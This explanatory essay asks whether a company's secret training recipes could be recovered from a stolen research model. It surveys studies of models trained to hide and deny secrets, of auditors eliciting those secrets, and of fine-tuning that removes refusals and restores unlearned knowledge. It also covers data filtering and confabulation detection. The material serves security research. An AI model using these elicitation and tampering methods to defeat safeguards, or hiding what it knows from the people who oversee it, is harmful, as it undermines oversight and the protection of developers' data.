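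GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the team tested it on, which suggests that the ability grows with general capability. Both models are now far out of date, and no one seems to have published a rerun of the five tasks on newer models.

### Recognising a method from an example

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model could recognise behaviour it had only read about. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin replies in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no sample replies. The team then showed the model a conversation in which it had apparently been replying in one of these styles, and asked the model its name.

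When shown replies in German, GPT-4o named Pangolin as the chatbot at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when shown no replies. It failed to identify the other two chatbots from their replies, and the smaller GPT-4o mini failed on all three, so the method worked in one case out of six.

If the model could reliably match a data schedule to the project that used it, that would help a thief get around internal code names. Someone who had never heard of Project Heron could show the model a similar schedule and ask which project used one like it.

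In a second experiment, the team trained GPT-4o in stages to use more and more words beginning with vowels. A version that had read about Axolotl reached 50% after four rounds, while one that hadn't took seven. A research model that had read the memo might likewise learn more quickly to plan training runs that way. But from the third round on, the GPT-4o version that had read about Axolotl called itself Axolotl less and less often, even as it behaved more like Axolotl.

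### Describing its own habits

A model can also pick up a habit in training and then describe it. Evans mentions an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to make risky financial choices, using data that never mentioned risk. The model then described itself as "risk-loving". *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites another of their results, in which a model trained on examples of insecure code described the code it wrote as insecure.

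A general trait like a taste for risk is much simpler than a recipe, but models can sometimes report numbers too. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices that followed hidden numerical preferences. The preferences the models reported afterwards correlated with the ones behind their choices. Without this training, the same models' reports were almost entirely uncorrelated with those preferences, so the trained models weren't just making sensible guesses.

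Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, followed this ability as it developed in open models. They invented 100 characters, each choosing between products of one kind. One of them, Gregor Samsa, chose between washing machines on features such as noise and price. A hidden formula decided which machine he preferred:

score = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + p₃a₃ + p₄a₄ + p₅a₅

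The a's are a machine's five features, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the p's are how much he cares about each feature. The model saw only which machine he chose from each pair. Afterwards, the team asked the model to state the p's and also worked them out from the model's own choices.

In the earlier of two saved copies of a model with 32 billion weights, the preferences shown by the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the true ones, where 1 would be perfect. But the preferences it stated had a correlation of only 0.25 with those it was using. In the later copy, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to use the preferences before it could describe them well. Smaller models in the same family also learned to choose well, but ordinary training never made them good at describing their preferences.

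This may be the closest published analogy to inferring a recipe from logs, since the numerical preferences resemble the effects of different settings on a run's score. It also suggests that a model's choices can reveal more than its explanations do. Atkinson and colleagues recovered the preferences by fitting a simple statistical model to the choices, even for the copy that described them badly. A thief could do the same by having a research model choose between pairs of planned training runs. But a correlation of 0.9 still allows substantial error in any one number.

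Training can also improve a model's ability to describe itself. Plunkett and colleagues did this by fine-tuning on examples of accurate reports. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes making many versions of one model, each with a known behaviour, and training a single adapter that gets all of them to describe their own behaviour. A model that at first can't explain what it has learned may therefore be able to after further training.

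### Combining two facts

The recipe may be split between documents. One might name the late-stage data schedule as Project Heron, and another might state that Project Heron raises the share of code to 45%. The model has to connect the two to answer a question about the schedule.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether models can combine facts from separate documents. They trained models on facts about invented people, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with 30 paraphrases of each, and then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models did well when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, all four models, including GPT-4o, did no better than chance, although they had learned the individual facts. Changing where in the network the facts were stored didn't help.

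The models did better than chance when both facts appeared in the same training document. They also reached about 20% accuracy when one of the facts was common knowledge from pretraining. A private fact may therefore be easier to combine with a public one than with another private one.

Newer models are much better at combining facts from pretraining. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, had models answer two-step questions without written reasoning, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. GPT-4 got 9.7% right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini's score fell to 34% on three-step questions, and every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's reasoning completely, so there is a small chance that it did some hidden reasoning.

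A thief can usually let the model reason at length before it answers, so the failures matter less than they might seem to. They matter more if the thief reads the model's probabilities for the next value in an unfinished configuration file, because the model then can't write anything first.

### What the logs could reveal

The runs below are invented. All five used the same code dataset, and a lower final loss is better.

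| Run | Late share of code | Increase begins | Learning rate at the end | Model size | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | No increase | Falls to zero | 1 billion weights | 2.440 |
| B | 30% | Last 10% | Falls to zero | 1 billion weights | 2.420 |
| C | 60% | Last 10% | Falls to zero | 1 billion weights | 2.420 |
| D | 30% | Last 30% | Flat | 1 billion weights | 2.450 |
| E | 60% | Last 30% | Flat | 1 billion weights | 2.450 |

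The best share of code can be inferred, even though no run used it. B and C differ only in their share of code and did equally well, while A, with less code, did worse. If the loss follows a simple curve,

loss = lowest loss + k × (share − best share)²

then the best share must be halfway between B's 30% and C's 60%, which is 45%. Fitting all three runs gives k = 0.00005, with shares in percentage points, and a lowest loss of about 2.409.

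This estimate is sensitive to random variation. Two runs with identical settings can end with slightly different losses because of random differences in how they started. If B had finished at 2.430 instead of 2.420, the same calculation would put the best share at 55%. With 400 runs, much of this variation would average out, but a model would have to learn far more than a few memorable results.

These runs can't show when the increase should start. D did worse than B, but it both started the increase earlier and kept the learning rate flat. E has the same problem. One more run could separate the two causes. Suppose run F used 30% code over the last 10% with a flat learning rate and finished at 2.445. The flat learning rate would then account for 0.025 of the 0.030 gap between B and D, and the early start for only 0.005.

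Without run F, a model could easily learn that starting early ruins a run. *Generalization or Hallucination?*, which tested five language models, argues that correct and false inferences of this sort come from the same mechanism. Models associate things that occur together in training, and the resulting inference is correct only when one really causes the other. A thief could copy run B's settings without knowing which part mattered, but would need to know that to adapt them to a different model.

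Some questions can't be answered from the logs. Every run used a model with 1 billion weights, so the logs don't show whether 45% is still best for a much larger one. The learning rate either stayed flat or fell to zero, so they also don't show whether lowering it in some other way would have worked better. If a model answered these questions confidently, its answers would have to come from somewhere else, such as published papers.

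### Would it work with real logs?

Research logs have some advantages over a typical archive. There may be hundreds or thousands of them on one subject, in a regular format, with each setting next to its result. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) offers some evidence that a model can learn from about this many. It reports that training on fewer than a thousand logged runs brought a model with 2 billion weights level with Claude Opus 5 at forecasting loss curves. Forecasting a run isn't the same as stating a rule, but someone could ask the model for forecasts at 20%, 30%, 40% and so on, and see where the predicted loss was lowest.

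A current model could also take the slower route of recalling as many individual runs as possible, writing them down and analysing them as a researcher would. Balesni and colleagues' results suggest that combining facts in writing is much easier than combining them silently. The recall is the step most likely to go wrong, because the logs would look almost identical apart from a few digits. A model that mixed up the losses of B and D would then do a sensible analysis of the wrong data.

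The main reason for doubt is that the successful experiments used simple hidden facts and training data that contained little except evidence about them. Treutlein and colleagues used thousands of examples for each city and 1,500 flips for each coin. Here, the model would have to draw several linked conclusions about amount, timing and learning rate from the 400 logs. Real logs would also contain crashed runs, changed datasets and bugs fixed halfway through. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to manage the more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

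Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that in many published cases, fine-tuning in effect adds one constant vector to the model's activations, which steers it towards a general concept. A taste for risk could plausibly work like that, but it is harder to see how one such vector could hold a recipe in which the right amount depends on the timing. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that performance varied with the complexity of the task, even with relations as simple as "less than".

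The model might reach even a correct answer without using the logs, since the general technique is public. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* found that leading models can already predict a good deal about training runs from the public record.

A large model trained on plenty of logs would probably learn the direction of the main effects, such as that more code late in training helps. It is much less likely to give exact figures reliably, or to separate the effects of settings that the company always changed together. This is a judgement from analogies, and the newest models could do considerably better than the ones in these studies.

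### An experiment that would settle it

The most direct test would use several hundred real training runs from one research programme. The researchers would first remove every memo, chat message and code comment that stated a conclusion. They would also remove later runs that used the winning settings. Otherwise a model could learn the 45% figure just because it had become the company's usual choice.

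They would then train three copies of the same base model:

- The first copy would train on the cleaned logs.
- The second would train on the same amount of other technical text and never see the logs.
- The third would train on the logs with the final losses swapped at random between runs. It would see which settings the company had tried, but nothing true about which ones worked.

Next, the researchers would ask all three about, say, 50 rules that an ordinary statistical analysis could recover from the logs. For each rule they would ask for an immediate answer, then an answer after long written reasoning, and then a choice between two planned runs. The important figure would be the difference:

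gain from the logs = share correct with the logs − share correct without them

If the first copy got 60% right and the second got 45%, the logs would have added only 15 percentage points. If the third copy also got 60%, the first had probably learned what the company tended to try rather than what worked. The most informative questions would be ones where the logs contradict published advice, because a model trained only on the papers should get them wrong.

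Existing public logs aren't ideal for this, because open projects usually publish their conclusions too, and the base model may already have been trained on them. Fresh runs of small models, or a company's own archive, would work better. If the gain is large, deleting the memos before training does little to keep the recipes out of the weights. If it is close to zero, a company could train on its raw logs at much less risk, provided it had really removed the conclusions.

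## Would training the model to keep secrets protect them after a theft?

A company that trains its research model on memos and logs could also train it not to discuss them. This trained-in confidentiality could prevent many careless leaks while the company runs the model, but it relies on the model's learned behavior, with no outside software to enforce it. A thief who holds the weights can alter them, so the training protects a recipe only if its effect survives those alterations.

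### Withholding and not knowing

Suppose two models both answer "I can't discuss our data schedule." The first was trained on the memo and then trained to refuse, while the second never had the memo in its training data. Only the first model's weights could contain the 45% figure.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of the difference. Unlearning means further training that is meant to make a model forget something. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training, and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has fully removed the answer only if

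I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In the invented company, this would mean that if the true figure had been 35% instead of 45%, the weights after unlearning would look no different. Teaching a model to refuse doesn't aim at this standard. It changes what the model says about the figure and may leave the figure where it was.

Filters that run as separate software wouldn't be in a stolen weight file. Even if the thief got them too, they would be very easy to disable, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review of safeguards for models with public weights.

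A learned rule can also depend on information from outside the model. For example, a model might discuss data schedules only when its instructions identify the user as a member of the pretraining team. That rule stops working after a theft because the thief, rather than the company, controls the instructions.

### An audit of three models with secrets

The most direct study of getting secrets out of models used small, artificial ones. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it:

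- The secret-word model gives hints about a word such as "gold" but never says it. The word itself never appeared in its training data, so the model had to infer it from 300 conversations full of hints. Another 150 examples taught it to refuse direct requests.
- The coded-instruction model receives a question along with an encoded instruction, such as to reply in Polish. It follows the instruction but won't reveal it.
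- The user-gender model answers as if it knows whether the user is a man or a woman, and denies knowing when asked.

The first and third were versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights, and the second was a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. The team checked that each model used its secret. They also mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data, to avoid the readable traces that Minder and colleagues found after narrow fine-tuning. In an earlier draft without this mixing, methods that read the secret-word model's internals looked unrealistically good.

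A smaller model then acted as auditor. It knew what kind of secret to look for and saw one exchange with the secret-keeping model, plus whatever a given technique had produced. It got one guess at the word or the gender, and five at the instruction. For the instruction, GPT-4 graded how close each guess was in meaning, and the best grade counted. These are the average scores when the prompts asked for the secret directly:

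| What the auditor had | Secret word | Coded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer only | 1% | 13% | 50% |
| An answer given after many examples of disclosure | 2% | 18% | 56% |
| An answer given with noise added to the activations | 1% | 17% | 57% |
| The best reading of the activations | 4% | 52% | 87% |
| A continuation of a reply the auditor had begun | 4% | 96% | 95% |
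| Text the model wrote in the user's role | 7% | 97% | 98% |

The last two techniques worked best in all three settings, though they hardly worked on the secret word. They have the model continue a text, and its training to refuse apparently didn't carry over well there. Cywiński and colleagues think the techniques did poorly on the secret word because fine-tuning had strongly suppressed that particular English word. Combining techniques raised the success rate.

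The auditor guessed the secret word more often from ordinary use of the model than from direct questions. When the model was giving hints, the auditor guessed correctly 42% of the time from the hints alone and 85% of the time when also given a reading of the model's activations. Readings from the original model, before it learned the secret, made the auditor's guesses worse, so the useful signal came from the training that taught the model the secret.

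*Activation Oracles* (2025) reports better results on the same three kinds of model, using a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) compares secret-word models that keep offering hints with models trained more strictly, which mostly refuse. The stricter models were better at staying silent, but the paper warns that silence doesn't show the word is absent from the activations.

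### From a secret word to a recipe

The scores of 95% and above are weaker evidence about stolen research models than they look. The coded instruction was in the prompt, so that test covered information the model had just read, and a thief who took only the weights wouldn't have the prompt. The user's gender was in the weights but had only two possible answers. Only the secret word was both in the weights and open-ended, and direct questioning revealed it at most 7% of the time.

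A recipe also differs from a secret word because it has several parts that depend on each other, and a thief may not know that it exists. The secret-word model was trained on hundreds of conversations built around one word, whereas a research model might have seen a memo only a few times among millions of documents. Cywiński and colleagues could also check each guess against the actual word.

Other differences favour the thief. The auditor was a small model working from one exchange, while a thief could use a leading model and ask thousands of questions. Cywiński and colleagues say that an ordinary conversation over several turns might have been enough to uncover the models' secrets. The models also had to use what they were hiding. A research model would have to do the same, so its plans for training runs could still reveal the recipe.

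Some real models withhold information because their developers trained them to. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions about politically sensitive subjects in China, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often gave false answers but occasionally gave true ones, so they had some of the knowledge. They revealed more facts when the researchers changed the form of the prompt, showed them truthful answers to other questions, or trained them to be honest in general. The best techniques also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no technique eliminated every false answer.

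The team chose questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, which would seem to make the task easier. But they expected the task to be even easier with subjects that the models always refuse to discuss, because a known way of altering the weights would probably remove most of those refusals.

### How long refusals and unlearning last

Someone who can train the model can easily undo its refusals. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier team overcame GPT-3.5's refusals by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples. Casper and colleagues report that people have already made thousands of versions of open models specifically to disable their safeguards.

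Someone who has a model's weights may be able to recover much of what unlearning was meant to remove. Che and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The original model got 70% right. After unlearning, it got 24–32%, compared with 25% for guessing. Attacks that only changed the prompt raised the score to 39% at most. Attacks that altered the weights or activations brought seven of the eight unlearned versions back to between 57% and 71%, and fine-tuning could undo the best methods within 16 steps.

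The eighth version stayed at 36%, but it was barely fluent, and its score on a conversation test fell from 7.8 out of 10 to 1.2. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found the same pattern. Models that unlearned a subject without much other damage regained 27 to 30 percentage points of accuracy after a modest attack, and the ones that seemed to resist had mostly lost their general abilities. A model with that much damage would be of little use to a company that needs a good research model.

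Such tests leave open whether fine-tuning uncovers old knowledge or teaches the subject again. Deeb and Roger designed an experiment to separate the two. They had a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, then retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Since knowing the year of one event doesn't help with another, any improvement on the untested fifth had to come from knowledge still in the weights. They measured

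recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods. So unlearning had hidden most of these facts without removing them.

The result was quite different for facts learned in fine-tuning, which matters because a research model probably learns its developer's notes late in training. Deeb and Roger taught the model invented birthdays and then had it unlearn them. With two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four choices. This is some of the best evidence that a company could really remove its notes from a model, although it comes from one dataset.

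The researchers also trained a model to hide some birthdays and give others, which is closer to training a model to keep secrets. To make sure the hidden birthdays stayed in the weights, they taught them to the first half of the network and trained only the second half to hide them. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, but retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. So learning a fact late in training doesn't protect it if the training that follows only hides it.

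Thieves would have a harder job than Deeb and Roger did, because this retraining requires some true facts of the same kind. A thief might have a few from the company's publications or former employees. The evidence is mixed on whether unrelated text would work instead. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which ten unrelated examples restored most of what a model had unlearned. But in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few related examples fully restored the knowledge, while unrelated ones failed.

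Newer methods have made some progress. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes an addition to existing methods that consistently reduced how much Deeb and Roger's kind of retraining could recover. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), none of the methods tested withstood fine-tuning, but the developer could reapply the unlearning afterwards with little compute. Reapplying it helps a company that still controls the model, but doesn't protect a stolen copy.

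Developers can also try to make a model hard to train at all. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested nine existing defences, and all nine failed within 23 to 70 steps at one typical training speed. They then designed a method that reshapes the weights to make training very slow without changing the model's answers. But they also proved that an attacker who knows enough about this defence, or about any in a broad class of similar ones, can restore fast training. The effort this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

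### Leaving a subject out of training

Models resist fine-tuning on a subject much longer if they never learned it in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models knew little about the subject and had no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. They still resisted after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood.

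O'Brien and colleagues don't consider this a large amount in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain, and note that the benchmark and datasets they used cost over $200,000 to make.

This difference matters much more for a company's secrets than for biology. An attacker can restore missing biology from scientific papers, but restoring a missing private recipe would require the recipe itself, which is what the thief was trying to get. Fine-tuning a model trained to withhold the 45% figure might bring it out. If the figure and everything implying it were absent from training, fine-tuning on public papers could not recover it, though the model might suggest something similar through reasoning.

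Two later studies used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases, as well as whole documents, from the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. The filtered model needed 13 times as much fine-tuning to reach the unfiltered model's level as a model that had undergone unlearning.

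In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of a model's pretraining data and, throughout pretraining, regularly trained the model to be worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The model, which had about 1 billion weights, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with a model trained on unfiltered data. With filtering alone, a model needed 0.10 million tokens, and with filtering and unlearning it needed 0.15 million.

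Even 2 million tokens, less text than twenty novels, is far below the 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' study. Much of the gap is probably because the two tests measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicts medical articles, and a model can get better at that by picking up their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues' biology test asked about specific facts. A thief also wants specific facts, so that test is the closer comparison.

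Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering and less well on niche topics, and a single recipe is a very niche topic. They cite work that found it ineffective for gpt-oss. Filters also remove a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one that caught 98% of the text it targeted, but more than half of what it removed was off-topic.

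The invented company would also have to catch every trace of the recipe, including the experiment logs that imply it.

### Why a research model can't leave out its research

Filtering secrets out of the training data protects them but also removes the benefit of training on them. If a research model is trained without the company's work on data schedules, a new employee can't rely on it to know which schedule the company uses, or that someone tried 60% code and abandoned it. The model would have to rediscover these things or read about them.

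A model may be able to use secret recipes that it reads in its prompt, without being trained on them. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data with a subject filtered out could answer questions about it when the prompt contained the relevant passage. They suggest that a developer could give only trusted users access to sensitive databases. A company could train its model on routine engineering records and keep its few most valuable recipes in a searchable store, though the model would then have to look them up when they were relevant.

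A developer could also confine the sensitive knowledge to particular weights during training. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes several methods for doing this, which let the developer delete those weights later. Instead of deleting them, the developer could perhaps store them on a separate, better-guarded machine and attach them only when needed. Nobody seems to have tried this with research notes, and a thief who copied both sets of weights would have the complete model.

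### How much trouble would confidentiality cause a thief?

Refusals alone would probably delay a thief only briefly. O'Brien and colleagues' full attack took 17 hours on two processors, or 34 processor-hours for about 10,000 steps. If the computing required rises in proportion to the number of weights, 100 similar steps on a model with a trillion weights would take roughly 50 processor-hours. The real figure would be higher, because such a model needs many processors working together and the thief would have to try several approaches. But a thief able to run the model at all would have enough computing power for this. Days or a few weeks seems a reasonable guess for a competent team, though no published test has measured the delay on a frontier model.

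Unlearning could hinder the thief more, especially for facts learned late in training, but the company's staff would also lose access to those facts through the model. It makes most sense for a copy whose users don't need them, such as a team outside research. The company would then have to guard the full version much more closely than that copy.

Confidentiality training may do more to make a thief unsure what the model knows than to slow the thief down. A thief who gets no answer can't easily tell whether the model is withholding the recipe or never learned it. Even after the thief removes the refusals, the model may invent an answer when pressed. Training the model on false recipes to add to the confusion could teach it more about the real ones. O'Brien and colleagues tried a similar approach with false biology documents and found that it often increased the model's measured knowledge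 of the real subject, perhaps because the documents still taught it the right concepts.

Refusals can also help the thief by revealing which topics the company considers secret. For example, a model might answer questions about optimizers and tokenizers but refuse every question about the last tenth of pretraining.

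## How could anyone tell a recalled recipe from an invented one?

A capable language model can write a plausible training recipe for any AI lab, including one whose methods were not in its training data. Suppose a thief asks the invented company's model what share of the data should be code at the end of pretraining, and it answers 45%. The model may have learned the figure from the memo, inferred it from published papers or made it up. The answer would look the same in each case, and the thief has no copy of the real recipe to check it against.

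A made-up answer of this kind is called a confabulation. It is fluent, specific and false, but given as if remembered. Several methods detect confabulations better than chance, but researchers have mostly tested them on trivia and science questions with public answers, so their accuracy on private recipes is unknown.

### Why models make things up

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

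"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces invented answers partly to pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't memorised one can't tell the right date from 364 equally plausible others. The paper's analysis implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A recipe stated in a single memo poses a similar problem. Published papers narrow the plausible range, which makes a recipe less arbitrary than a birthday but also makes a wrong answer harder to spot.

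Post-training often makes the problem worse. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 5% chance of being right does better by guessing. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposes taking points away for wrong answers. If the penalty were one point, guessing would raise the model's expected score only when it had a better than 50% chance of being right. Training a research model this way would make it more useful to the lab and to anyone who stole it.

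Training a model on new facts can also make it less reliable about old ones. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues trained a model only on facts it didn't know. It answered 37.5% of test questions correctly when they stopped training early, but 25.8% once it had learned the new facts.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with 8,000 familiar facts and 8,000 unfamiliar ones. Accuracy on other familiar facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unfamiliar ones. Penalising the model for drifting from its earlier answers cut the drop to about 2 points. Without the penalty, the model still answered about 95% of the newly taught questions correctly, but it had been trained on those exact questions, unlike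 a model trained on memos.

The damage came mainly from new names that resembled old ones. Even a million facts about random identifiers did almost no harm. Training a research model on notes about the company's data schedules might therefore make it recall published schedules less accurately. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites work showing that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts. A model that had learned "45%" from the memo might also give that figure when asked about the share of mathematics.

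### Asking the same question many times

If a model is guessing, its answers may vary from one attempt to the next. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped the ones that meant the same thing, even if the wording differed. In its simplest form, the measure is

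semantic entropy = −sum of p(group) × log₂ p(group)

where p(group) is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers give 45%, the entropy is zero. If five give 45%, three give 40% and two give 30%, it is about 1.5 bits.

The usual score for such methods is AUROC, the chance that the method rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69–0.70 for three other methods. Some errors came from the grouping, which could treat a full date and the year alone as different answers. It might likewise separate "raise code to 45%" from "use much more code", although both could come from the same memo.

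The method can't catch a model that makes the same mistake every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated errors that models repeated in all 15 extra samples from errors that varied. Semantic entropy scored 0.82–0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36–0.54 on the repeated ones. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of a small Llama model's false answers were identical across ten runs.

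A model can repeat the same mistake about a recipe for many reasons. For example, it might always give the 30% from the company's many old configuration files, or the figure from a well-known published recipe.

### How sure the model says it is

The thief could also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 61.7% for the 87 conjectures that were clearly stated and still open, but it settled nine of them (10.3%).

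The model's ranking was more useful than its percentages. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. A thief with 100 supposed recipes could use a similar ranking to decide which to check first, although predicting success on a proof isn't the same as knowing whether one remembers a fact.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested confidence more directly, with 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some required exact recall, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book. They scored 15 models by the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Someone who guessed at random and always said "25%" would score 0.1875, where lower is better. Five models did worse than that, while the two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1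 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. So the value of a model's stated confidence depends heavily on the model.

Newer models still differ in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In question-answering tests with AI agents, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got about 82% right, although its stated confidence was about 98%. The accuracy of Anthropic's Fable 5 was much closer to its stated confidence.

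*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found that models can also be very confident in a wrong answer when they have the right one stored. Confidence in a recipe can also be ambiguous, because a model may be confident that 45% code is a sensible choice without any memory of the company choosing it.

### Signals inside the model

Someone with the weights can also look at the model's activations as it answers. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features inside Google's Gemma 2 models that respond to familiar names and others that respond to unfamiliar ones. The same features distinguished familiar from unfamiliar basketball players, films, songs and cities. When the team strengthened the "familiar" feature, the model invented details about a player who didn't exist.

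A thief might use such features to test which names on a list of possible projects the model recognized. If "Project Heron" registered as familiar, that would suggest the name was in the training data, but it wouldn't show that the model's description of the project was accurate.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same limit for internal signals in general. Some false answers have little to do with what the model has learned about the subject, such as a random city given as the birthplace of an unknown person. Others come from a strong but misleading association. For example, a model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together. On a Llama model, detection methods scored 0.86–0.93 on the first kind of false answer and only 0.48–0.69 on the second.

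Only about 16% of the Llama model's errors were of the harder-to-detect kind, but the share rose from about 1% for the least popular subjects to nearly 30% for the most popular. If research notes follow the same pattern, it would be easiest to get answers about the topics the company wrote about most, but errors on those topics would be the hardest to detect.

Activations can still provide information beyond what the model says. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models have a fairly accurate internal estimate of whether they are right, which is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. In Tan and colleagues' tests, small classifiers trained on activations did better than semantic entropy on repeated errors, scoring 0.69–0.79 on a set of questions they hadn't trained on. A thief could train such a classifier on public facts but would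 have no private facts to test it on.

### Comparing with a model that never saw the notes

A more direct check is to put the same question to a similar model that lacks the private training. In the earlier example of the unfinished configuration file, the research model gave 0.45 a probability of 60%, and the public model gave it 2%.

Cywiński and colleagues made this kind of comparison with their secret-keeping models. The original models, which hadn't been trained on the secrets, scored at or near chance on tasks that required them. But one original model could already decode hidden instructions to some extent, so not all of the trained model's skill was new.

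Public knowledge causes the same problem with recipes. If both models give 45%, the figure may have come from a paper or from sensible reasoning, and it may also be in the private notes. Comparing their answers doesn't show which of these is true. A newer research model may also have been trained on papers that the public model wasn't, which would make a published method look private. The company's base model from just before the private training would be a better comparison, if the thief had it.

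Asking the model whether a method is already public wouldn't reliably show whether the model recalled or invented it. When ChatGPT listed 100 conjectures for Khaitan and colleagues, it described five as open even though published work had already resolved them.

An unrelated model can also help classifiers detect repeated errors. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which one Qwen model repeated the same mistake, a larger Llama model repeatedly made that mistake on only 9.6%. Adding the second model's activations to the classifiers described above raised their scores on repeated errors to 0.79–0.88. But the second model probably helped because it had learned something about the trivia and science in the test, and it would have learned nothing about a private memo.

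Even a large difference between the two models shows only that the private training changed the answer. The training data could have contained an abandoned setting, an old one, or a proposal that nobody adopted.

### Putting the checks together

Suppose the thief starts by giving the 45% figure a 20% chance of being the company's real setting. A check passes 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. That is about as good as semantic entropy's average, since a yes-or-no check with those pass rates has an AUROC of 0.80. If the claim passes, Bayes' rule gives

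new odds = old odds × (pass rate for true claims ÷ pass rate for false claims)

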